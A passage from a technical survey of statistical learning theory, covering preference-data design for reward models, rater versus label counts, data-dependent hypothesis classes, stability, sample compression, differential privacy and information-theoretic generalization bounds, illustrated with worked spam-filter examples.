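When a pair contains a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the better one is the chosen response 64% of the time in the independent version with $N=2$, and 85% of the time with $N=4$. In the usual version it is always the chosen response, because the annotator saw both and picked the best. No finite difference in reward gives a probability of 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The fitted reward then depends on the limit the developer puts on the hypothesis class. More data won't fix this failure of realisability, because it comes from how the developer built the pairs.

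For a bounded, convex class, the problem shrinks as $N$ grows. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between the two versions' reward margins is at most of order $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random, and falls exponentially in $N$ when the rejected response is the worst one. In both cases, the limit is a reward that ranks responses correctly.

The margins between responses grow in proportion to $N$, which makes their order easier to learn, but a large $N$ also concentrates the pairs on the very best responses and makes comparisons between middling ones rare. Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect with a ratio they call connectivity, which acts as an inverse coverage constant and can shrink exponentially in $N$. Their accuracy guarantee holds for any chosen distribution of test pairs, but it weakens as connectivity to those pairs falls. It also covers only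 the independent version and requires the class to contain the target reward.

In their synthetic experiments, larger $N$ was better for small samples, but from 8,192 pairs upwards $N=2$ did as well or better, beating $N=8$ by as much as 10 percentage points at 131,072 pairs. They found no such reversal with real prompts and responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The $N=16$ option needs a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. A reward model supplied these labels, so the experiment didn't test the trade-off with human raters who sometimes miss the best candidate.

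### Few raters with many labels

People also differ in what they prefer, and more labels from the same people can't average those differences away. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound that separates the number of raters from the number of labels. A developer draws $m$ raters at random from a population of users, and each labels $n$ comparisons. For one fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, let $v_w$ be the variance of the loss within a rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and $v_b$ the variance between raters' average losses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss is within

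$$\frac1{3m}\Big[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\Big(\frac{v_w}{n}+v_b\Big)}\Big],\qquad g=\ln(2/\delta),$$

of the expected loss for a new user from that population. This is Bernstein's inequality applied to the $m$ raters' averages, which are independent and have variance $v_w/n+v_b$. As $n$ grows, the first variance disappears and the second remains.

With $v_w=0.04$, $v_b=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound gives:

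| Raters | Labels from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, going from 100 labels each to an unlimited number barely reduces the bound. Spreading the same 10,000 labels over 10,000 raters makes it seven times smaller. 10,000 labels from 100 raters give about the same variance as 480 labels from different people. Colouring would count them as only 100 labels and give a gap of 0.136, because it ignores how small the differences between raters are.

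Barreto and colleagues note that the bound is smallest with one label per rater, but recruiting and training raters costs money. If a new rater costs as much as 25 labels, collecting $\sqrt{25\,v_w/v_b}=10$ labels from each rater gives the lowest variance for a given budget. A budget equal to the price of 10,000 labels then pays for about 286 raters, whose labels are equivalent to roughly 1,020 independent ones. With the same budget, collecting either 1 or 100 labels per rater would give the equivalent of about 385 independent labels.

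All these figures are for a new user. If the developer cares only about new comparisons by the same 100 raters, all 10,000 labels count, as they did for the single rater in the discussion of mixing. Then only $v_w$ matters, and Bernstein's inequality gives a gap of about 0.0056. Barreto and colleagues call generalisation to new users inter-user and generalisation to new data from the same users intra-user.

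Their version for a whole hypothesis class replaces $g$ with $\ln(2N_\alpha/\delta)$, where $N_\alpha$ is a covering number. It needs a correction because it takes both variances from the candidate with the largest total loss variance, which may be the wrong candidate. Suppose 1,000 raters give a very large number of labels each. Model A errs on a random half of every rater's comparisons. Model B errs on all comparisons by 51% of people and on none by the rest. Model A has a slightly larger total variance, none of it between raters, so the stated bound on the excess loss at $\delta=0.05$ is about 0.006. But in about a quarter of samples, B errs for fewer than 500 of the 1,000 raters. The developer then picks B, whose excess loss of 0.01 exceeds the bound.

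Using the largest value of $v_w/n+v_b$ in the class fixes this. If no candidate's variances exceed those above, the gap for a list of a million models is at most 0.14 with 100 raters and 100 labels each, and at most 0.014 with 10,000 raters.

Barreto and colleagues created synthetic raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a response, such as its length. They varied how many raters labelled a fixed set of training prompts and responses. Their reward model learns features that all users share and a separate set of weights for each person, which it can fit to a new user from about 30 comparisons. Its accuracy on 500 new users rose with the number of raters, consistent with the bound. Such a model can also reduce $v_b$, because it can predict different choices for people who disagree. The synthetic raters all followed the assumed form of preference exactly, unlike real people.

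### Prompts and raters together

Real datasets usually have both kinds of group at once. Suppose 100 raters each judge the same 100 pairs, one per prompt, which gives 10,000 labels. Split the loss variance of 0.05 into 0.01 between raters, 0.01 between prompts and 0.03 for everything else. The variance of the average loss is then

$$\frac{0.01}{100}+\frac{0.01}{100}+\frac{0.03}{10{,}000}\approx0.0002,$$

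which corresponds to about 246 independent labels. If every label concerned a different prompt, the second term would almost vanish and the figure would be about 480 again. After that, only more raters would help.

InstructGPT had plenty of prompts, but OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors to do the labelling. With an illustrative value of $v_b=0.01$, the bound for a fixed model and 40 raters stays above 0.083 however many comparisons they label. The bound also requires the raters to be a random sample of the population of interest, but OpenAI selected its contractors with a screening test. A guarantee from their labels would therefore cover people who might have passed that test, not the customers who wrote most of the prompts.

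As a partial check, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers without the screening test. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original group. This suggests the original labellers weren't unusually uniform, but high agreement within each group doesn't show that the two groups prefer the same responses. OpenAI also took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and kept each customer's prompts within a single part of the data, which is a form of splitting by group. Its validation loss therefore estimates performance on prompts from new customers, as judged by the labellers.

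## Hypothesis classes fitted to the sample

The training sample helps determine which hypotheses belong to a data-dependent class. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster et al., 2019) divides learning with such a class into two stages. First, a procedure uses the sample $S$ to construct a class $\mathcal H_S$. Then a training method uses the same sample to pick a model from $\mathcal H_S$. Engineers work this way whenever they choose features, normalise inputs or train a representation on the same data they later use to fit a model. For example, an engineer with 10,000 messages might find the five words that best separate spam from other mail, and then consider every rule that uses only those five words.

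A data-dependent bound uses the sample only to measure the complexity of a fixed class. As *Model Selection and Error Estimation* explains, penalties that are valid for every distribution may be too conservative for the one at hand. This led to penalties computed from the data, such as those of Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, and of Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Let $\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H)$ be the Rademacher complexity averaged over the random signs only, with the sample held as observed. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every member of a fixed class has a gap of at most $2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. Measuring the complexity on the observed sample, instead of averaging it over samples, triples the last term, and the proof still needs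 a fixed class.

Choosing within a fixed class in several steps is also harmless. The engineer can decide after seeing the data whether to use rules with two, three or four conditions, because all those rules were on her list beforehand. The union of all the classes her procedure could return is also fixed, but Foster and colleagues point out that it can be so rich that the bound becomes uninformative, as with the birthday mappings.

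### A union bound over a family of classes

The basic repair accounts for the two stages separately. It assumes that every class the procedure could return belongs to a family $\mathcal H_1,\dots,\mathcal H_K$ that the engineer could have written down before seeing the data. It also assumes that each class in the family has its own guarantee, which fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. By the union bound, all $K$ guarantees hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the one for the class she ends up with holds too, however she picked it. With Rademacher complexity as the guarantee for each class, this gives

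$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H_k)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every }k\text{ and every }h\in\mathcal H_k.$$

The complexity is that of the chosen class alone, and the search over classes adds $\ln K$.

The addition is tolerable for the five-word rules. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has about $2.7\times10^{19}$ sets of five, so $\ln K$ is 44.7. Five words can be present or absent in 32 patterns, which allows $2^{32}$ rules per set. If the engineer had fixed the five words in advance, the gap for 10,000 messages and $\delta=0.05$ would be 0.036. Choosing them from the sample raises it to 0.059.

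Now suppose she lists every word that is more common in the sample's spam than in its other mail, and flags a message when more than half its words are on the list. Her class contains a single rule, but the list could be almost any subset of the vocabulary, so $K$ is about $2^{20{,}000}$, $\ln K$ is about 13,900, and the bound on the gap is 0.83. The rule may still work well. The bound is this large because it counts every possible list, even though most samples from one mail stream would produce similar ones.

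The family has to include the classes she would have built from other samples. If a program selects the class, its code determines the family. If she reads the messages and uses her judgment, nobody can list the alternatives, but she can still bound their number by limiting the length of a class's description in a language fixed beforehand. A limit of 100 characters at 8 bits each allows $2^{800}$ classes. With a million rules in each class, the gap is 0.17, compared with 0.030 for one class fixed in advance.

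An infinite family of classes needs a cover. One class is within $r$ of another if every rule in the first has a counterpart in the second whose loss differs by at most $r$ on every message. If every class in the family is within $r$ of one of $N$ fixed classes, those $N$ classes form a cover, $N$ replaces $K$, and the gap grows by at most $2r$.

### Hierarchies that depend on the data

Structural risk minimisation chooses from a sequence of classes of increasing size. It adds a penalty to the lowest training loss in each class and picks the class with the smallest total. The penalty is usually based on a bound on the largest gap between training loss and expected loss in that class. In the original version, the sequence is fixed before the data are seen.

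In *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998) use the sample to assign rules to levels of the hierarchy. The standard example is based on the margin, the distance from a linear classifier's boundary to the nearest training example when it classifies them all correctly. Which classifiers have a margin of at least 0.1 can't be determined before seeing the sample. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues define a "luckiness" function, of which the margin is one case, that scores each rule on the sample. They require a rule's luckiness on the observed sample to limit how many ways rules at least as lucky could label that sample together with a second, unseen one. This condition makes the usual counting argument possible, but Foster and colleagues note that it is very technical and that few luckiness functions satisfy it apart from the margin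 and a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension measured on the sample.

Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002), in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, treat using the data to choose a hypothesis class as a separate design step, followed by minimising empirical risk within that class. Their complexity measure adds extra examples to the training sample and counts the labellings of this larger sample that are possible under all the classes the procedure could build from subsamples the size of the training sample. This count is finite even when the procedure could return infinitely many classes.

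Classifiers built from the sample can have bounds that don't depend on the number of features. Suppose the engineer considers, for every pair of messages in her sample, the rule that gives a new message the label of whichever of the two it more closely resembles. Infinitely many such rules are possible, but each comes from one of only about 50 million recipes of the form "compare with messages $i$ and $j$". Given messages $i$ and $j$, the rule is fixed and the other 9,998 messages are independent of it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its loss on those messages. A union bound over the recipes gives a gap of 0.033 for any measure of resemblance she fixed in advance, however many features it uses.

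The penalty grows with the number of messages that determine the class. If $p$ messages determine it, the logarithm is at most about $p\ln n$. If all 10,000 messages do, a combined sample of 20,000 contains about $e^{13{,}900}$ possible training samples, and the bound can be as useless as the one for the word list.

Foster and colleagues prove a version for any bounded loss, using a form of Rademacher complexity. With 10,000 extra examples in the argument, the terms other than the complexity already add up to 0.14. They think such bounds are also often insufficient because the bounds ignore how alike the classes from similar samples are.

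### Why the complexity of the fitted class is not enough

The standard bound can fail if it uses the complexity of $\mathcal H_S$. For the memorising rule, that complexity is zero, so the bound on the gap would be 0.012, but the actual gap was 0.4.

Foster and colleagues check that the classical comparison with an imaginary sample $T$ remains valid when the class depends on $S$. Only the random swaps between $S$ and $T$ cause trouble, because they change the class. Let $S^\sigma$ be the sample obtained from $S$ by putting in the $i$th example of $T$ wherever the random sign $\sigma_i$ is $-1$. The complexity that the proof needs is

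$$\mathfrak R_n^\diamond=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_{S^\sigma}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i^T)\Big],$$

where $z_i^T$ is the $i$th example of $T$, $\ell(h,z)$ is the loss of $h$ on $z$, and the expectation is over both samples and the signs. The difference from the ordinary definition is that the class changes with the signs. On average over samples, the largest gap in $\mathcal H_S$ is at most $2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$.

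We can calculate this for the memorising rule. When $\sigma_i=-1$, the message $z_i^T$ is in the training sample and the rule gets it right. When $\sigma_i=+1$, the message is new and the rule errs with probability 0.4. The average of $\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i^T)$ is therefore 0.2, and the bound $2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$ is 0.4, which equals the true gap. The complexity of the realised class does not capture this gap because it keeps the class fixed while the signs change.

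### Hypothesis-set stability

The bound by $2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$ concerns an average over samples. To get a guarantee with high probability, Foster and colleagues limit the effect of any one example on the class. A procedure is $\beta$-stable if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

$$\text{for every }h\in\mathcal H_S\text{ there is an }h'\in\mathcal H_{S'}\text{ with }|\ell(h,z)-\ell(h',z)|\le\beta\text{ for all }z.$$

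The condition applies to the class as a whole, so the training method may still select a very different member when a training example changes.

Consider the largest gap in $\mathcal H_S$, and replace one example. The training loss of any fixed rule changes by at most $1/n$. Moving from a rule to its counterpart in the new class changes the expected loss by at most $\beta$ and the training loss by at most $\beta$. The largest gap therefore changes by at most $1/n+2\beta$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that change little when one example changes, then shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h\in\mathcal H_S$ satisfies

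$$L(h)\le\hat L(h)+\min\{2\mathfrak R_n^\diamond,\bar\chi\}+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The alternative term $\bar\chi$ helps when the members of each class are nearly alike. Replacing a random training example $z$ with a fresh one gives a new class, and $\bar\chi$ bounds the average of the largest amount by which a member of the new class can have a higher loss on $z$ than a member of the old class. It can be chosen to be at most $\beta$ plus the average diameter. The diameter of a class is the largest difference between two members' losses on a training example, averaged over the training examples.

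If the procedure returns the same class for every sample, then $\beta=0$, $\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$ is the ordinary Rademacher complexity, and the theorem becomes the standard bound. If it returns a single model, the diameter is zero and $\bar\chi$ can be taken as $\beta$. The gap is then bounded by $\beta+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which has the usual form of a uniform-stability guarantee for a training algorithm. With 10,000 examples, $\beta=1/n$ and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is about 0.037.

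The factor $1+2\beta n$ makes this bound useless when $\beta$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. For that case Foster and colleagues prove another bound on the gap,

$$\sqrt e\,\chi+4\sqrt{\Big(\frac1n+2\beta\Big)\ln\frac6\delta},$$

where $\chi$ is defined like $\bar\chi$ but for the worst sample. For a single model, a million examples and $\beta=0.001$, this gives 0.39, while the earlier bound gives 2.4. A further bound has a better rate in $\beta$, but its constants and logarithms push it above 4 even for 10,000 examples and $\beta=1/n$.

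Stability and the union bound suit different procedures. When the engineer keeps the five best words, changing one message can replace the fifth word. A rule based on the old word may then have no close counterpart in the new class, and with a loss of 0 or 1 the only possible $\beta$ is 1. The union bound handles that case easily. It fails for procedures that can return a huge number of classes, but stability can help if those classes change smoothly with the data.

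### Learned features

Among other applications, Foster and colleagues analyse a representation trained on the sample. Let $\Phi_S$ turn a message into a list of numbers, and suppose that changing one training message moves $\Phi_S(x)$ by at most $\Delta$ for every $x$. The engineer then picks a function $f$ from a fixed set and predicts with $f(\Phi_S(x))$. If $f$ changes by at most $\gamma$ per unit of distance and the loss by at most $\mu$ per unit of prediction, then keeping $f$ and replacing $\Phi_S$ with $\Phi_{S'}$ changes the loss by at most $\mu\gamma\Delta$, so $\beta = \mu\gamma\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is of order $1/n$, the last term of the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, however unstable the choice of $f$ is.

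They apply this to principal components regression, which projects the inputs onto the $k$ directions in which the sample varies most and fits a linear function there. One new example changes the sample's covariance matrix only slightly, so the directions also move only slightly if the $k$th and $(k+1)$th eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix differ by some $\lambda > 0$. For inputs of length at most $r$ and a large enough sample, $\Delta$ is of order $r^3/(\lambda n)$. With $r=\gamma=\mu=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, 10,000 examples and the unstated constant taken as 1, $\beta$ is 0.001 and the bound on the gap is about 0.28.

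The engineer doesn't need stability in this case. A linear function of the projected input is also a linear function of the original input, with a weight vector of the same or smaller norm. Every possible $\mathcal H_S$ therefore lies inside one fixed class, the linear functions whose weight vectors have norm at most $\gamma$. The standard bound for that class is 0.032 with the same numbers, and it doesn't require an eigenvalue gap.

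The theorem is more useful when the possible feature maps are too varied for any small fixed class to contain them. Suppose the features come from a nonlinear network and the engineer has a list of a million functions $f$, fixed in advance. Each $f$ defines a procedure that trains the features on the sample and then applies $f$. If $\beta=1/n$, the single-model stability bound applies to each procedure, and a union bound over the procedures gives a gap of 0.087 with 10,000 messages. This bound doesn't depend on the number of feature maps that training could produce.

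The guarantee then depends on whether $\Delta$ is of order $1/n$, which is hard to prove for networks. The available proofs for non-convex losses need step sizes that shrink roughly like $1/k$ at step $k$.

Foster and colleagues also analyse bagging, which combines models trained on subsamples of $p$ examples. Even if the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the prediction, the complexity term for 10,000 messages is 0.29 when $p=10$ and 0.92 when $p=100$. Bagging usually draws subsamples about as large as the full sample, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

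### Random hypothesis sets

Most training methods make random choices, such as the order of the examples, so one sample can lead to different classes. The main class of interest is the set of all checkpoints in a training run. A bound on the largest generalization gap in that set covers whichever checkpoint the developer keeps, even if she decides when to stop by watching the training loss.

Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, fit most recent results into one template. Up to constants, the largest gap is at most the square root of

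$$\frac{\text{complexity of the realised set}+\text{dependence of the set on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bounds for compressed language models described earlier assign fixed weights to the models in a fixed class, and they are not vacuous. The claim used to motivate this work, that any uniform bound over a fixed class must be vacuous in deep learning, is therefore too strong unless "uniform" means that every model gets the same allowance.

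Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, derive such a bound without any stability condition. They fix a probability distribution $\pi$ over possible classes before seeing the data. Training then draws a class $\mathcal W$ from a distribution $\rho_S$ that depends on the sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, the largest gap in $\mathcal W$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

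$$2\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal W)+\frac1\lambda\Big[\ln\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal W)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big]+\frac{9\lambda}{8n}.$$

The bound now uses the complexity of the realised class on the actual sample, which the memorising rule seemed to rule out. The extra logarithm compensates for this by comparing how likely the class was under $\rho_S$ with how likely it was under $\pi$. If the procedure isn't random and $\pi$ gives equal weight to $K$ classes, the logarithm is $\ln K$, as in the union bound. With 1,000 classes, 10,000 messages and the best $\lambda$, the terms after the complexity add up to 0.067. If messages vary continuously, the memorising procedure returns a different class for every sample, so no fixed $\pi$ can give positive weight to them all, and the condition that makes the ratio finite fails.

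Adding noise during training can keep the ratio finite, because different samples then lead to overlapping distributions of classes. Dupuis and colleagues use this for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every moment. For a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameters, the largest gap over the run, averaged over the noise, is of order $L\sqrt{bT/n}$, where $T$ is the training time and $b$ is the inverse temperature, which is high when there is little noise. Sampling from a Bayesian posterior requires $b$ to grow in proportion to $n$, so the bound doesn't shrink with more data.

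The framework also improved earlier results that measure a run by its fractal dimension, which describes how fast the covering number grows as the covering distance shrinks. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) needed a separate stability assumption to simplify its measure of dependence, and its bound shrank like $n^{-1/3}$. Dupuis and colleagues get a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ without that assumption. But for most training methods nobody can compute the ratio, and it may be infinite.

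Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace it with a stability condition adapted to random training. Take two samples that differ in $J$ examples, and train on both with the same random choices. Any model picked from the set for one sample must have a counterpart in the set for the other, and their losses on any example may differ by at most $J\beta$, averaged over the random choices. The bound for $n$ examples is then

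$$\mathbb E\big[\text{largest gap in }\mathcal W\big]\le2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_{\tilde S}(\mathcal W)\big]+2J\beta,$$

where $\tilde S$ is a set of $J$ fresh examples and $J$ divides $n$.

The proof divides the sample into blocks of $J$ examples and replaces one block with fresh examples before training again. Each hypothesis in the original set has a counterpart in the new set whose expected loss and loss on the old block each differ by at most $J\beta$. The new set doesn't depend on the old block, so the classical argument applies to the new set on that block. Averaging over the blocks gives the bound. The complexity is that of the realised set, measured on independent data, but only $J$ examples count towards it.

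Suppose a run has 1,000 checkpoints, $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1/n$. The best block length is between 400 and 500, and the bound on the expected largest gap is 0.27. If the same stability holds for every checkpoint and every fixed random seed, the union bound over recipes is much smaller, at 0.067 with 95% confidence. The bound of Tuci and colleagues needs stability only on average over the seeds, and it can use the geometry of the run, so that checkpoints lying close together increase the bound less than 1,000 separate models would.

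The complexity $\mathfrak R_n^\diamond$ is an average, so a developer with a second sample could estimate it from a moderate number of randomly mixed samples. Tuci and colleagues argue that it is impractical because evaluating it takes a number of training runs exponential in $n$, but this is true only of calculating it exactly.

Their own bound is hard to use in practice because $\beta$ can be large. For convex, smooth losses and $T$ training steps, they derive a $\beta$ that can be of order $T^2/n$, and the best bound is of order $\beta^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, a run of 1,000 steps would need a billion examples to bring $\beta^{1/3}$ down to 0.1. Their experiments estimate $\beta$ numerically and find that it falls as $n$ grows, which supports the approach but doesn't prove that the condition holds for every pair of samples. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies the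 same condition to a random attractor, the set of models towards which training settles in the long run, and also assumes stability.

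## Limiting what the choice of class learns from the sample

The union bound was useless for the engineer's word list because it did not account for how similar the lists from different samples would be. If most samples lead to nearly the same list, the one she made contains little information about which messages she drew. Information-based guarantees use this fact by replacing the logarithm of the number of classes with the amount of information the choice of class contains about the sample.

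The unit is the nat. Picking one of $K$ classes reveals at most $\ln K$ nats. If a choice costs $k$ nats and the chosen class contains a single rule, the gap is typically at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 messages and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.012 at 0 nats, 0.072 at 100 nats and 0.22 at 1,000 nats. The word list required 13,900 nats. It is a simple learned feature map that turns each message into the share of its words on the list, and it is a good test for each way of counting.

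### Rebuilding the choice from a few examples

A sample compression scheme selects $k$ training examples and rebuilds the fitted model from those alone. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (2024) traces the idea to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1986. The rules that compared a new message with two sample messages are a compression scheme with $k=2$.

The argument for those rules works for any $k$. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, the proof can't fix the model before drawing the sample, because the retained examples are themselves random, so it fixes their positions instead. Write $\hat L_{\text{rest}}(h)$ for the average loss on the other $n-k$ messages. A union bound over the $\binom nk$ possible sets of positions then gives

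$$L(h)\le\hat L_{\text{rest}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n-k)}}.$$

For $k=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the choice of positions contributes 77 nats and the gap is 0.063. If the model makes no mistakes on the remaining messages, its expected loss is at most 0.0080.

The scheme may also store a short message, whose length adds to the total description length. In an example from *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), a rule that splits on one feature needs one training example to mark the threshold and a message naming the feature and the direction of the split. With 20,000 features, the total description length is 20 nats, which gives a gap of 0.034, even though infinitely many thresholds are possible.

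In some schemes, deleting examples outside the compression set never changes the result. *Boosting, Voting Classifiers and Randomized Sample Compression Schemes* (2024) calls these schemes stable and credits the idea to Bousquet and colleagues. Stability allows a tighter bound. If the 10,000 messages are divided into 20 blocks of 500, the ten retained messages lie in at most ten blocks, and training on those blocks alone gives the same model. The union bound then covers only the 184,756 ways to choose ten blocks out of 20, and for each choice the other 5,000 messages are not used in training. The bound for a model that makes no mistakes on the sample falls from 0.0080 to 0.0030.

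The support vector machine, a linear classifier with the widest possible margin, has this property. If it separates the data, it can be rebuilt from $d+1$ of the examples, where $d$ is the number of features, according to *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020). Ten messages are therefore enough for nine features. The features have to be fixed in advance, because if the engineer learns them from the sample, deleting a message can change the features and therefore the classifier.

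The word list fails this test because it depends on word counts in all 10,000 messages. The engineer could instead build a list from 100 messages that she picks after seeing the whole sample. Identifying those messages would take 557 nats and give a gap of 0.17. In *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, the rebuilding function is a neural network trained on other tasks. It turns a few examples and a short message into a predictor. Since the network doesn't depend on the new sample, only the examples and the message add nats.

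*Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression* (2023) cites a proof that learnability and compressibility are equivalent for general learning problems. A compression scheme therefore exists whenever learning is possible, but it need not return the same model as the engineer's training method.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of outcomes,

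$$\Pr(A(S)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(A(S')\in O).$$

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that a differentially private procedure can choose the hypothesis class for a later analysis of the same data. Suppose the later analysis has a guarantee that fails with probability at most $\beta$ for each class fixed in advance. If the choice of class is $\varepsilon$-differentially private with $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$, the guarantee for the chosen class fails with probability at most $3\sqrt\beta$. The later analysis doesn't have to be private.

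Their proof uses $g(S)=\ln\big(\Pr(A(S)=y)/\Pr(A=y)\big)$, which measures how much more likely an outcome $y$ is for the sample $S$ than on average. By Jensen's inequality, $g$ has mean at most zero over independent samples. By privacy, changing one example changes $g$ by at most $\varepsilon$. By McDiarmid's inequality, $g$ is therefore unlikely to be much larger than $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, even though $n$ changes of size $\varepsilon$ could add up to $\varepsilon n$.

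Dwork and colleagues call the largest possible value of this logarithm, over samples and outcomes, the max-information. If it is $k$ nats, the choice can multiply the probability of any failure by at most $e^k$. For independent examples, a private choice costs at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2n}2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta')}2}$$

nats, apart from an exceptional event of probability $\beta'$. Choosing among $K$ classes also has bounded max-information in this approximate sense, so an engineer can combine private steps with steps that have few possible outcomes.

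She would need $\varepsilon=0.02$ to guarantee a gap of 0.020 for the word list with 95% confidence. Replacing one message could then change the probability of any list by only about 2%. She could achieve this by adding random noise to the word counts before making the list. If each message has at most 100 different words, replacing one changes up to 200 counts, and the standard method adds noise of typical size $200/\varepsilon=10{,}000$ to each count. The largest possible count is also 10,000, so the list would be nearly random. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noise would be 2,000 and the guaranteed gap 0.059. With $\varepsilon=1$, the guaranteed gap would be 0.51.

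A compression set reveals ten messages exactly, which no private procedure may do, whereas a private choice can depend slightly on every message. Privacy composes. If each of ten steps is private with $\varepsilon=0.002$, the whole sequence is private with $\varepsilon=0.02$, even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Dwork and colleagues point out that earlier notions of stability don't have this property.

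McDiarmid's inequality can't be used in the same way when the data are dependent, but max-information is still at most $\varepsilon n$ for any distribution of the sample. Keeping this bound to 5 nats with 10,000 messages would require $\varepsilon=0.0005$. The later analysis would still need its own guarantee for dependent data, such as a blocking bound.

### The reusable holdout

Engineers often check models on a holdout set kept apart from the training data. Each result can influence the next model, so after a few rounds the models are no longer independent of the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 features of pure noise. The simulated analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The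 resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that hides the holdout set from the analyst. For each rule the analyst submits, it compares the rule's average loss on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training loss, so the analyst learns only that the two losses are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout loss with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to 50% for the noise features. In a second simulation, with 20 weakly informative features, the analyst still found a good classifier.

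The simulation used much less noise than the theorem requires. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples. If the analyst fixed all 1,000 rules in advance, about 530 examples would be enough.

A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, tells the analyst only whether a rule has overfitted and gives no corrected estimate when it has. If the analyst asks up to 1,000 questions and stops after ten positive answers, the answers can reveal at most 54 nats of information about the sample. With the same tolerance and confidence, a union bound over the possible sequences of answers requires only about 3,200 examples.

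### Mutual information

Max-information takes the worst case over samples and outcomes, whereas mutual information takes an average. For a sample $S$ and fitted model $W$,

$$I(S;W)=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\frac{\Pr(W\mid S)}{\Pr(W)}\Big].$$

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for losses between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb E[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}.$$

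Russo and Zou had earlier proved a version for finite classes that uses only the mutual information between $W$ and the list of all candidates' training losses. That quantity is never larger than $I(S;W)$, but Xu and Raginsky consider $I(S;W)$ much easier to evaluate.

This bound is smaller when different samples produce similar word lists. Suppose 19,000 of the 20,000 words are so clearly associated with spam or with other mail that nearly every sample gives them the same classification, and the other 1,000 are borderline. The list then carries at most about $1{,}000\ln2=693$ nats of information about the sample, and the average gap is at most 0.19, compared with 0.83 from the union bound.

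The engineer can't verify this from her one sample, because mutual information depends on how the list would vary over all the samples she could have drawn from an unknown distribution. The bound also applies only to the average gap. For a choice that reveals 77 nats, the average gap is at most 0.062, but Xu and Raginsky's high-probability version gives a bound of 0.56 at 95% confidence. The second bound is larger because the average gap can be small even when a procedure occasionally fails badly. For example, a procedure that memorises the sample 5% of the time and ignores it otherwise reveals, on average, at most a twentieth of what it would if it always memorised the sample.

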